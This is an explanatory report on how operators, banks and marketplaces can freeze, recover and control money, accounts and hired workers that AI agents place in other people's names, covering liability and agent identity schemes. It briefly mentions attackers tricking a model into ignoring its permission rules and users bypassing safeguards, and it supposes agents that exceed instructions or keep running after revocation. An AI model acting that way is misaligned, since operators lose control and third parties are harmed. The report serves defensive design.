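Suppose someone posing as a supplier tricks a shop's agent into paying a $60,000 invoice. The money arrives in the account of Ray, a mule in Ohio. Half an hour later Ray sends $50,000 to Mia in Texas, and two hours after that Mia sends $40,000 to Lim's account in Singapore. For simplicity, each transfer arrives immediately.

The company notices the theft after an hour. Ray's bank takes another hour to freeze his account and disclose where the money went. Mia's bank takes two hours to do the same. The request to Singapore passes through the FBI, FinCEN and a foreign agency, and takes a day.

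| Account | Money arrives | Largest transfer out | Bank freezes the account | Money left to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, Ohio | At the start | After half an hour | After 2 hours | $10,000 |
| Mia, Texas | After half an hour | After 2½ hours | After 4 hours | $10,000 |
| Lim, Singapore | After 2½ hours | Unknown | After 28 hours | Less than $6,000 |

The last figure assumes that the money leaves Lim's account as quickly as it left the British mule accounts in the Lloyds records, where less than 15% remained after a day. In that case, the company saves less than $26,000 of its $60,000.

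Each account needs its own request because a bank can block only the accounts it holds. Ray's bank can't freeze Mia's account, and until it checks Ray's payments, nobody on the company's side knows about Mia. An American official also can't give orders to a bank in Singapore. The FBI's team shortens the search by asking banks for details of the "second hop", the next account the money went to, and then requesting a freeze there too. When thieves take over a victim's account, they may instead send 50 or more payments to different recipients at the same time, so the team may have to contact many banks at once.

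The delays can be added up. Let *n* be the time before the victim notices, *rᵢ* the time it takes to freeze account *i* and learn where the money went next, and *hᵢ* the time the money stays in that account. The freeze at account *k* comes too late if

*n* + (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) > *h*₁ + … + *h*ₖ.

For Mia's account, the left side is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours and the right side is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 hours, so the freeze is 1.5 hours late. If the company had noticed the theft at once and both American banks had responded within an hour, Mia's bank would have frozen her account after two hours, with all $50,000 still in it. With the $10,000 in Ray's account, all the stolen money would have been saved. Noticing the theft sooner helps at every later account, while a faster reply from one bank helps only at that account and the ones after it.

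### When the freeze is a mistake

A bank that blocks Mia's account in four hours has had no time to find out whether she was the thief's partner, believed she was working for a payroll company, or was a victim herself. In March 2025 a buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to what looked like a title company's account. The FBI's team had the account frozen and then learned that its owner had fallen for an overpayment scam, in which a fraudster sends someone too much money and asks them to pass on the excess. The fraudster had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

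The freeze was still useful. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it. The account had to be blocked whether or not its owner was innocent, but prosecuting the owner would require quite different evidence.

Banks argue that if they investigated before freezing an account, the money would be gone. A customer may hear only that her account has closed, partly because UK law makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal a report of suspected money laundering if that could harm an investigation. Courts have supported banks that act on a genuine suspicion. In 2012, the High Court dismissed Jayesh Shah's claim for more than $300 million against HSBC's private bank, which had delayed four of his transfers.

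Critics reply that this makes innocent customers suffer for the bank's mistake. Within days, a person without a working account may be unable to pay rent or receive wages. Withers notes that someone under a UK order can ask the court to release money for living expenses, a business and sometimes legal fees, but they must know they can apply. The Act allows compensation when a freeze leads to no forfeiture, but only in exceptional circumstances. In Singapore, 10 of the 12 people under restriction orders had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses. The police approved the requests. The banks said a gentler restriction, such as a daily limit, would need significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritise it.

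How much evidence a freeze should require depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a freeze saves $2,000 if the money is stolen, and costs an innocent holder $50 a day in late fees, borrowing and missed work. If *p* is the probability that the money is stolen and *d* the number of days, the freeze does more good than harm when

2,000*p* > 50*d*(1 − *p*).

*p* needs to be only about 2.4% for a one-day freeze, but above 60% for a 60-day freeze. On these figures, banks are right to block suspicious money for a day on thin evidence, and critics are right to object if the block continues for months without new evidence. UK magistrates can set a freeze shorter than two years, but the test is reasonable suspicion whether it lasts a week or the full two years.

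Nobody publishes a reliable rate of mistaken freezes. If 1% of British firms' account closures for suspected muling in 2025 were mistakes, those mistakes affected about 2,400 people. In an operation by ten jurisdictions in the first half of 2026, police seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 frozen accounts, an average of roughly S$2,000 each. They investigated over 7,500 people, or one for about every 13 frozen accounts. One person can hold many accounts, but it seems unlikely that police had questioned every holder.

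Sharing information can speed up freezes, but it can also make mistakes more damaging. In a Singapore trial, police gave selected banks a list of scam-linked accounts and their holders. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. If an innocent person's name were on such a list, several banks might turn her away at once. In 2026, Singapore also expanded its restrictions to stop people it has identified from opening cryptocurrency accounts and from using the national digital identity to register for bank accounts, phone lines and companies. Someone shut out this way may have to rely on a relative's account, which creates another account where the holder's name hides who controls it.

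Singapore's parliament debated the fairness of the proposed orders in September 2026. Fadli Fawzi praised the progress police and banks had made but singled out the clauses on disabling accounts for scrutiny (*Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026). The minister, Goh, agreed that members had raised important points about using the powers responsibly and fairly (*Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, 2026).

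### Suing a holder who refuses

When the police have no crime to investigate, an operator has to bring a civil claim. If it knows only an account number, it may first need a court order that makes the bank identify the customer. It can also ask the court to freeze the account until the trial, but English courts normally require an applicant to promise compensation if the freeze proves unjustified, a risk that the police do not take on.

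If the sign-maker took $2,500 for materials and never made the displays, the operator can sue for breach of contract. But sometimes there is no contract, for instance when an agent pays the wrong person or asks someone to keep money for a vague later project. The claim is then usually for unjust enrichment, the rule that a person may have to return a benefit that she has no good legal reason to keep. English courts ask four questions:

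1. Did the defendant receive a benefit?
2. Was it at the claimant's expense?
3. Was the enrichment unjust, for example because the claimant paid by mistake?
4. Does the defendant have a defence?

A holder's best defence is often that her position has changed. If the sign-maker honestly believed the $2,500 was hers and gave $1,000 of it to a charity she wouldn't otherwise have supported, she may have to return only $1,500. She loses this defence if she spent the money after learning of the mistake. A clear letter from the operator therefore helps both to persuade her and to show in court when she knew.

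The second question is harder to answer when money passes through a chain of accounts. The company's money went to Ray, who then paid Mia. Courts generally look for a direct transfer between claimant and defendant, with exceptions, so a claim against Mia is harder and may depend on tracing the stolen money into her account. Lim is further removed and in another legal system.

The holder may also argue that the payment had an illegal purpose. Courts were long reluctant to help anyone recover money paid under an illegal bargain, so the recipient could sometimes keep it. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), Mr Patel had paid Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never came, and Mr Mirza placed no bets but kept the money. The UK Supreme Court held that he had to repay it.

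The majority replaced a rigid rule with three considerations for courts: the purpose of the law the claimant broke, any other public policy that refusing the claim would affect, and whether refusal would be a proportionate response. Repaying Mr Patel put both men back where they had started and did not reward insider dealing.

Suppose an agent pays a man $3,000 to write false reviews of a rival shop, and the operator stops the agent before the man writes any. He can't keep the money merely because the job was illegal. The operator's case may be stronger than Mr Patel's, because the operator never intended anything unlawful and a court can consider how deliberately each side acted. The result is less certain if the man has already posted the reviews, since the operator would then be asking for its money back after receiving what the money bought.

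Even against a holder who can pay, a lawyer could cost more than a claim for $2,500 is worth.

### When a hired person commits a crime

Under English law, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime is an innocent agent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, illustrates this with an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife.

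The rule holds whoever used the innocent person responsible for the crime. This works badly when an AI agent gave the instructions, because courts do not treat software as having a guilty mind. They have to consider the operator instead, who may not have intended the crime.

A worker who does know can be guilty in her own right, even if nobody can convict whoever gave her the task. To be an accessory, she must know the essential facts that make the act a crime. Krook adds that a worker who suspects the truth and takes care not to ask may count as knowing. But criminal damage requires only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and the main UK money laundering offences require only that the person suspects the money comes from crime.

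People who move money therefore have less protection than people who run errands. A worker asked by an agent to buy a backpack will not normally become an accessory because of a faint worry that something is wrong. But if the agent asks her to receive and forward £5,000, a real suspicion that the money is stolen can be enough to convict her. A mule who suspected nothing has not committed the main offences, although police in the Ipsos study believed that even an unwitting mule has broken the law.

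### Who answers for an agent's crime

Krook observes that software can now hire people for physical jobs, and asks who would be guilty if those jobs added up to a crime. He presents three scenarios, in which the "user" is what this report calls the operator.

| Scenario | User | Developer of the AI | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told to "make me lots of money" sets up an illegal pyramid scheme | Not liable, having intended no crime | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
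| Nobody can identify the user or tell what they wanted | Not liable in practice | Unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |
| A user directs a team of agents, which hire people for separate parts | Depends on intent | Very unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |

Krook's analysis adds two more scenarios: a user who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime, and a group of users who act together. Counting the user, agent, developer and worker in each of the five scenarios gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine, and concludes that the law has a responsibility gap.

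The count overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agents, which no court could convict in any scenario. Of the 15 outcomes for people and companies, only four are without liability. The gap is still real in the first scenario, where the user did not intend what happened, the developer did not foresee it and the workers may not have known about it.

A user who asks an agent for a small fraud and gets a large one may be harder to convict than Krook suggests. Relying on a 1985 case, he says a user who intends a smaller crime may be liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence that a person intended to assist the crime.

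Krook proposes three new forms of liability for users. Negligence law could cover harm that an ordinary user should have foreseen, and it would cover more as the risks of agents became common knowledge. Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards could become an offence, although he recognises that this might catch honest researchers. The third form is based on the Animals Act 1971, which holds a keeper responsible for some dangerous animals without proof of fault. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for what it did next. Applied strictly, this would include an operator that had revoked every credential but left the software running elsewhere, so operators would have a strong reason to check that it had stopped.

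Krook proposes holding developers liable as companies, so that a prosecutor would not have to find one employee who intended the harm. He uses an Australian idea, systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and practices can reveal its state of mind. A firm that released an agent without testing it could count as reckless. For harm to society as a whole, he proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, as for manufacturers whose chemicals get into rivers. He rejects punishing the AI agent itself, because a user could start another copy.

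### Should workers be liable without fault?

In his introduction and conclusion, Krook also proposes strict liability for workers where a risk is common knowledge. He is milder when he discusses workers themselves, requiring knowledge for criminal liability. He expects a duty of reasonable care to develop, under which someone who accepted a huge transfer from an agent without checking would be negligent.

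There is a case for the stricter rule. If nobody can identify the user, the worker may be the only person a court can reach. A worker who cannot plead ignorance also has a reason to ask questions, and prosecutors would not have to prove what she was thinking.

But strict liability improves behaviour only if people can do something to reduce the risk. Suppose that a job has a probability *p* of forming part of a crime, that checking costs the worker *c* and lowers the probability to *q*, and that the penalty is *F*. Checking is worthwhile to her if

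(*p* − *q*)*F* > *c*.

In Krook's example of a terrorist plot, different people buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage, find a sporting event and buy tickets. Each task is legal, and none reveals the plan. However carefully the buyer of the backpack checks, *q* stays almost equal to *p*, so no penalty makes checking worthwhile, and she can avoid the risk only by refusing the work. With a one-in-1,000 risk and a $50,000 penalty, her expected cost is $50, twice the $25 median price on RentAHuman, so a sensible worker would refuse honest jobs too. Chemical manufacturers are in a much better position, because they can inspect their own tanks and insure against leaks.

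Strict liability could also make money harder to recover. Operators and banks need holders to come forward quickly, but a mule who realised what she had done would have a reason to keep quiet if she were already guilty. Her messages may also be the best evidence of who intended what. Krook gives the example of an agent that tells a worker its user asked for one thing but it has decided to ask for another. Such a message could help to clear the user.

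A duty of care limited to tasks with obvious warning signs is easier to defend. The worker does not need to know the plan to recognise a request to receive and forward money, open an account for someone else or hand over a login. Checking for such requests does reduce the risk, and she loses little honest work by refusing them. Singapore took a similar approach in 2023, when it created offences of rash and negligent money laundering. In the first half of 2026, its police investigated more than 2,900 suspected mules and scammers and charged at least 470.

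## Keeping an agent's resources in its operator's name

An operator can avoid many of these claims and freezes by having its agent buy things, open accounts and hire people in the operator's name from the start. The agent can still find a supplier, compare prices and discuss terms, but the operator is the party to the contract and can end it without asking a contractor or a stranger to do so. Andon Labs followed this rule when it employed the staff Luna had chosen.

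The rule also makes the operator responsible for the bills. A company that signs a three-year lease owes the rent even if it switches its agent off in the first month. To limit that risk, the company can sign through a subsidiary whose directors it appoints. A contractor who signed the lease in his own name would take on the risk for the company, but he would also decide who used the premises.

### Payroll, leases, accounts and mailboxes

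| Resource | What the agent may do | What the operator keeps | How the operator ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Interview applicants, plan shifts | Employment contracts and payroll | Gives notice under the contract |
| Premises | Find and compare them | Lease, deposit and spare keys | Gives notice under the lease |
| Supplier accounts | Place orders up to a limit | The account and the administrator's login | Removes the agent, then closes the account |
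| Other online accounts | Use them for its work | Recovery mailbox and phone number | Resets the passwords |

An agent that can add people to the payroll might add an invented person like Martin Hale if a fraudster sent it a convincing application. Someone at the company should therefore check each new employee's identity before the first payday. Wages should also go directly to each worker. If the agent sent a shift leader $1,200 to pay three colleagues, she would hold the company's money until she paid them.

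If the company had booked the launch hall itself, contractor B could have organised the same evening without controlling the $1,500 deposit, and the company could have cancelled with the hall directly.

If a supplier will refund returned goods to any account the customer names, an agent can turn an ordinary purchase into a payment to a stranger. The operator should agree with its suppliers that refunds go only to the account that paid.

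Anyone with access to an account's recovery mailbox can reset its password, so the mailbox should be on the operator's own internet domain and the agent should not have access to it. The agent can use a different mailbox for daily work. The operator also needs to keep renewing the domain, because if it lapses, the next person to register it may receive the password resets.

The agent can use an account without knowing its password. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes a vault that stores passwords and gives the agent only a reference, called a handle. The operator can revoke access by invalidating the handle. Anyone who copied what the agent held would not have the passwords.

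### A limit on what can leave

Some money has to leave the operator's name, because workers and small suppliers expect payment and sometimes an advance. Let *P* be the advances that people already hold, *L* the most the agent can pay to individuals in a day, and *d* the number of days before the operator notices a problem and stops the payments. The amount in other people's hands, *H*, is then limited by

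*H* ≤ *P* + *L* × *d*.

With a $500 daily limit and no existing advances, at most $2,000 can be outside the operator's name after four days. If people already hold $1,000 in advances, the maximum is $3,000.

The agent that sent contractors A and B a total of $4,000 would have needed eight days under this limit, or a person's approval for a larger payment. The limit would also have delayed A's honest $2,500 advance for materials. A business that regularly makes larger payments could instead allow $2,000 a day and check every day, which gives the same $2,000 maximum between checks as a $500 daily limit with checks every four days.

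If each check takes $10 worth of somebody's time, checking daily instead of every fourth day adds three checks, or $30, every four days. Under a $500 daily limit, it also lowers the maximum possible loss by $1,500. The extra checks are worth the money only if they prevent a loss of that size at least once every 200 days. For a small shop, an automatic alert whenever the agent pays someone new is probably a better choice.

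The limit has to be in the bank's or payment company's software, where the agent cannot change it. South and colleagues argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce permissions on their own, and that an attacker may trick a model into ignoring them. They recommend having an AI model translate a person's wishes into precise rules, which the person reviews and ordinary software enforces. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them. A shop owner who has to approve every $12 purchase may approve a $1,200 one without reading it.

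If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent could send $2,500 instead of $2,000 in a 96-hour period that begins at noon, because the period touches five calendar days. A limit on the total sent in any 24 hours avoids this. A limit that covers only payments to individuals would also have missed the $8,000 that went to Lantern Ltd, the company with a nominee director. It is safer to count payments to any person or company the operator has not approved.

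The formula covers only money. If the agent orders $5,000 of displays on credit, the operator may owe the sign-maker $5,000 even though no money has left the operator's account.

### A register and a shutdown notice

The operator also needs a register of everyone the agent engages. The register should list each person's name and telephone number, what the agent asked for and promised, and any money, goods, keys or accounts the person holds. The agent can fill in much of this, but it may leave something out, so the operator should compare the entries with its own bank statements and the agent's messages. If the operator finds a payment to someone who isn't on the register, it has good reason to telephone them.

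The operator should write to everyone on the register on the day it shuts the agent down. The notice should state when the agent stopped acting for the operator, tell people to ignore later instructions from the agent, and name a person to contact. It should also explain what happens to unfinished work. Contractor A needs to know whether the company still wants its displays before she buys more materials.

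Notice should end any apparent authority the agent had. Once A has read it, she can hardly claim to believe that the agent still acts for the company, so the company has a strong defence if she accepts another order from the agent. A notice in A's spam folder gives weaker protection, so the operator should ask for a reply and telephone anyone who doesn't send one, starting with those who hold the most money.

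A notice of this kind can look like fraud because it arrives unexpectedly, contains news of a change of contact and may include a request to return money. If the operator gives each contractor the name and number of a human contact when the work begins, the contractor can call that number to check. The notice should not include a request to send money to a new account.

Contract terms can make the position clearer before anything goes wrong. An operator could agree with each contractor that:

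- the agent's power to give instructions ends when the operator sends notice;
- orders above a stated sum need confirmation from a named person;
- instructions about where to send money come only from that person;
- unspent advances go back to the account that paid them.

A contractor who has signed these terms will find it harder to argue that she reasonably relied on a large order from the agent alone. But the operator has to follow them too. If it paid for six $800 orders without the confirmation its contract required, she could reasonably conclude that it no longer cared about the limit.

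### Showing others whom an agent acts for

B recognised his client only by its messages. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of a particular plane. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to documentation about the system, past incidents and any other instances that this one created or came from.

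If an agent started flooding suppliers with faulty orders, the suppliers could report its ID to the company that runs the AI system for the shop, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Several complaints about one ID would give that company reason to investigate, shut the agent down and tell the shop. If a supplier only cancelled the agent's login, the agent could still go to another supplier.

The ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks, in which someone alters an ID on its way to the recipient, forges one, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can help against them, but they can't show that the ID's original information was correct.

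An ID of this kind need not name the operator. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes linking an agent to its operator with three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. The delegation token can also include an expiry date and an address where others can check whether the user has revoked it. If B checked the token before he transferred the hall booking, he would see that the company had withdrawn its permission.

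How much B learns depends on how the user proved their identity. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account or to a stronger digital identity. B would learn from an email account only that somebody with access to it had authorised the agent, not whether he was dealing with a real company.

Longer chains are harder to verify. Suppose the shop's agent asks an events agent for help, and that agent asks a booking agent to reserve the hall. *AI Identity* reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the person who first gave it. The hall also could not identify which agent made the booking from technical details like model and version, because two agents from the same software release can share both, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out.

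People like B also receive messages from other people, who have no agent ID. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a service that deals only with agents could require IDs, but this would be harder for anyone who also deals with non-agents. An agent could leave out its ID and pass as an ordinary customer.

### The card networks in late 2026

Visa and Mastercard have begun to identify agents that make payments. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent digitally signs its request, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Visa vets the agents first, VentureBeat reports. The merchant learns that the agent is approved and is there to browse or buy, and whether the customer already has an account, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard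 for secure agentic transactions*. The agent can also send payment information.

Mastercard's Agent Pay checks that the buyer has authorised the agent, and tells the merchant and the bank that issued the card that an agent is making the purchase. A related system, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the market was in its "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

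| Scheme | What a bank can see | What a marketplace or merchant can see | What a hired worker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI instances (proposal) | Which instance it is and, if included, its past incidents | The same | The same, if the marketplace passes it on |
| Delegation tokens (proposal) | Whom the agent acts for and what it may do | The same | The same, if she has software to check the token |
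| Visa's protocol | With Visa's payment tokens, that the card credential belongs to an agent | That Visa approved the agent, what it wants and whether the customer is known | Nothing, unless she takes payment through a merchant that uses it |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That an authorised agent is paying | The same | Nothing, unless she takes payment through a merchant that uses it |

These schemes were still expanding and being tested at the end of 2026. In November, Visa (2026) opened its Agentic Ready test programme to merchants and payment firms, with more than 140 initial participants. More than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had already joined. Some tests involve payments between businesses. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* describes a pilot in which agents paid approved invoices through suppliers' websites.

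The industry is also trying to make the systems compatible. The FIDO Alliance (2026), a standards body best known for passkeys, announced in April that it would develop common specifications from contributions by Google and Mastercard. In August, about two dozen firms joined a group to standardise authorisation and risk management for agents' payments, according to *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes a similar effort in September.

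Card schemes help an operator control its agent's purchases, because the operator can cancel the payment credential. They give much less control over money held in other people's names. If the agent pays a sign-maker by ordinary bank transfer, her bank sees a deposit from a company and has no indication that software chose her.

### What marketplaces could do

A marketplace has more information than either bank, because it handles both the agent's request and the worker's reply. It could tell workers when the requester is software. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agents to identify themselves as non-human when they deal with people, as some laws already require of bots. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, although Chan and colleagues note that people may still not know which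 one.

RentAHuman could have disclosed more without asking its customers anything. It labelled nearly every requester as human, but its servers gave each account a prefix that showed whether it used the website, the API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing workers this channel along with an accurate label. The channel alone doesn't show whether a person approved the offer, so a useful label would distinguish "posted by software" from "posted by software and approved by a named customer".

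Marketplaces should also verify who is paying, because a worker who receives too much money or doubts an instruction needs a real person or company to contact. Verification may cost less than the number of offers suggests. The 99 offers that reached RentAHuman through its API and MCP came from 28 accounts or keys, so 28 checks would have covered them all. At an assumed $5 each, the checks would have cost $140, or about $1.41 per offer, compared with a median price of $25 per worker.

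Payments in cryptocurrency would need a separate check, because a wallet address does not normally include its owner's name. Thirteen of the 303 offers were priced in cryptocurrency. A marketplace also has to be careful with its marks of approval. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman's "certified" badge on several problematic offers, where it may have reassured workers who should have been suspicious.

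A marketplace's clearest duty is to refuse offers that pay people to open accounts for somebody else, because an agent's operator cannot revoke those accounts. Simple keyword rules caught such offers in Mehta and Deshkumar's test. Refusing them would also block some honest work, since software companies pay people to test their sign-up pages. A marketplace could allow those tests if the customer proved that it owned the website and if the tester's account was closed afterwards.

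For other risky offers, Mehta and Deshkumar propose that a person approve any request that exceeds a set price or number of workers, or that falls in a sensitive category. They would also stop a requester from cancelling payment after people have applied. Better protection for workers also helps operators. A worker who trusts the platform has less reason to move to a private messaging app, where neither the marketplace nor the operator can see what the agent asks her to do.

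A marketplace could also pass on the shutdown notice, because it has a record of everyone who accepted work from the agent's account, including people missing from the operator's register. The operator would have to show that the account is its own, since otherwise a stranger could dismiss another company's workers.

### How much each party needs to know

Identifying agents also creates records about their users. An agent that books its user's travel, orders medicine and looks for a new job could leave the same ID with every company it contacts. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could track people through these IDs, much as they do with cookies across websites. Thieves or governments might also obtain the database that connects IDs to users. If companies added information about users to predict fraud, some people could lose access to services unfairly.

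These risks are a good reason to give each party only the information it needs. A bank has to know the operator's legal identity. A marketplace needs that identity and proof of who pays. A worker earning $25 needs to know that the requester is software, that the marketplace has checked the operator, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. She doesn't usually need the home address of an operator who runs a small business with an AI agent. The marketplace could keep the operator's details and disclose them in a legal dispute.

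Verifiable Intent similarly limits a merchant, a card issuer and a dispute-resolution system to the minimum data each needs, according to FIDO Alliance. Digital credentials that let a user disclose selected facts could limit data sharing in the same way outside card payments. But *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* notes that reproducing revocation and renewal at scale with these credentials takes extra work, while existing login systems already support both. An operator mainly concerned with stopping its agent quickly may be better off with existing login systems for now.

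Requiring IDs everywhere would also burden people who run AI models on their own computers, since they have no provider to issue one. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. Agents without IDs could keep using services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. That seems a reasonable compromise when an agent is checking opening hours or making a small purchase. But the possible harm to a worker justifies insisting on a verified operator when an offer would put money or accounts in her name.

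### Unpaid helpers and unknown accounts

None of these measures binds a person who helps an agent for free. She has no contract with the operator, and the operator's bank statement shows no payment to her. If she opens an account for the agent with her own passport, the spending limit is irrelevant, and the operator won't know to send her a notice. A marketplace can't help either if the agent reached her by email.

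Agent IDs do not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people could lend their IDs or pass on what they obtain with them, and compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors. An unpaid helper could also buy something herself and give it to the agent without lending an ID. Every company involved would correctly identify her as a human customer.

An operator can look for accounts it doesn't know about by searching the agent's mailbox for welcome emails, confirmation codes and password resets, and by checking its browsing history and text messages. If the agent used a free mailbox the operator has never heard of, those traces may be missing. The account could then stay open until its holder closed it or the provider noticed something wrong.
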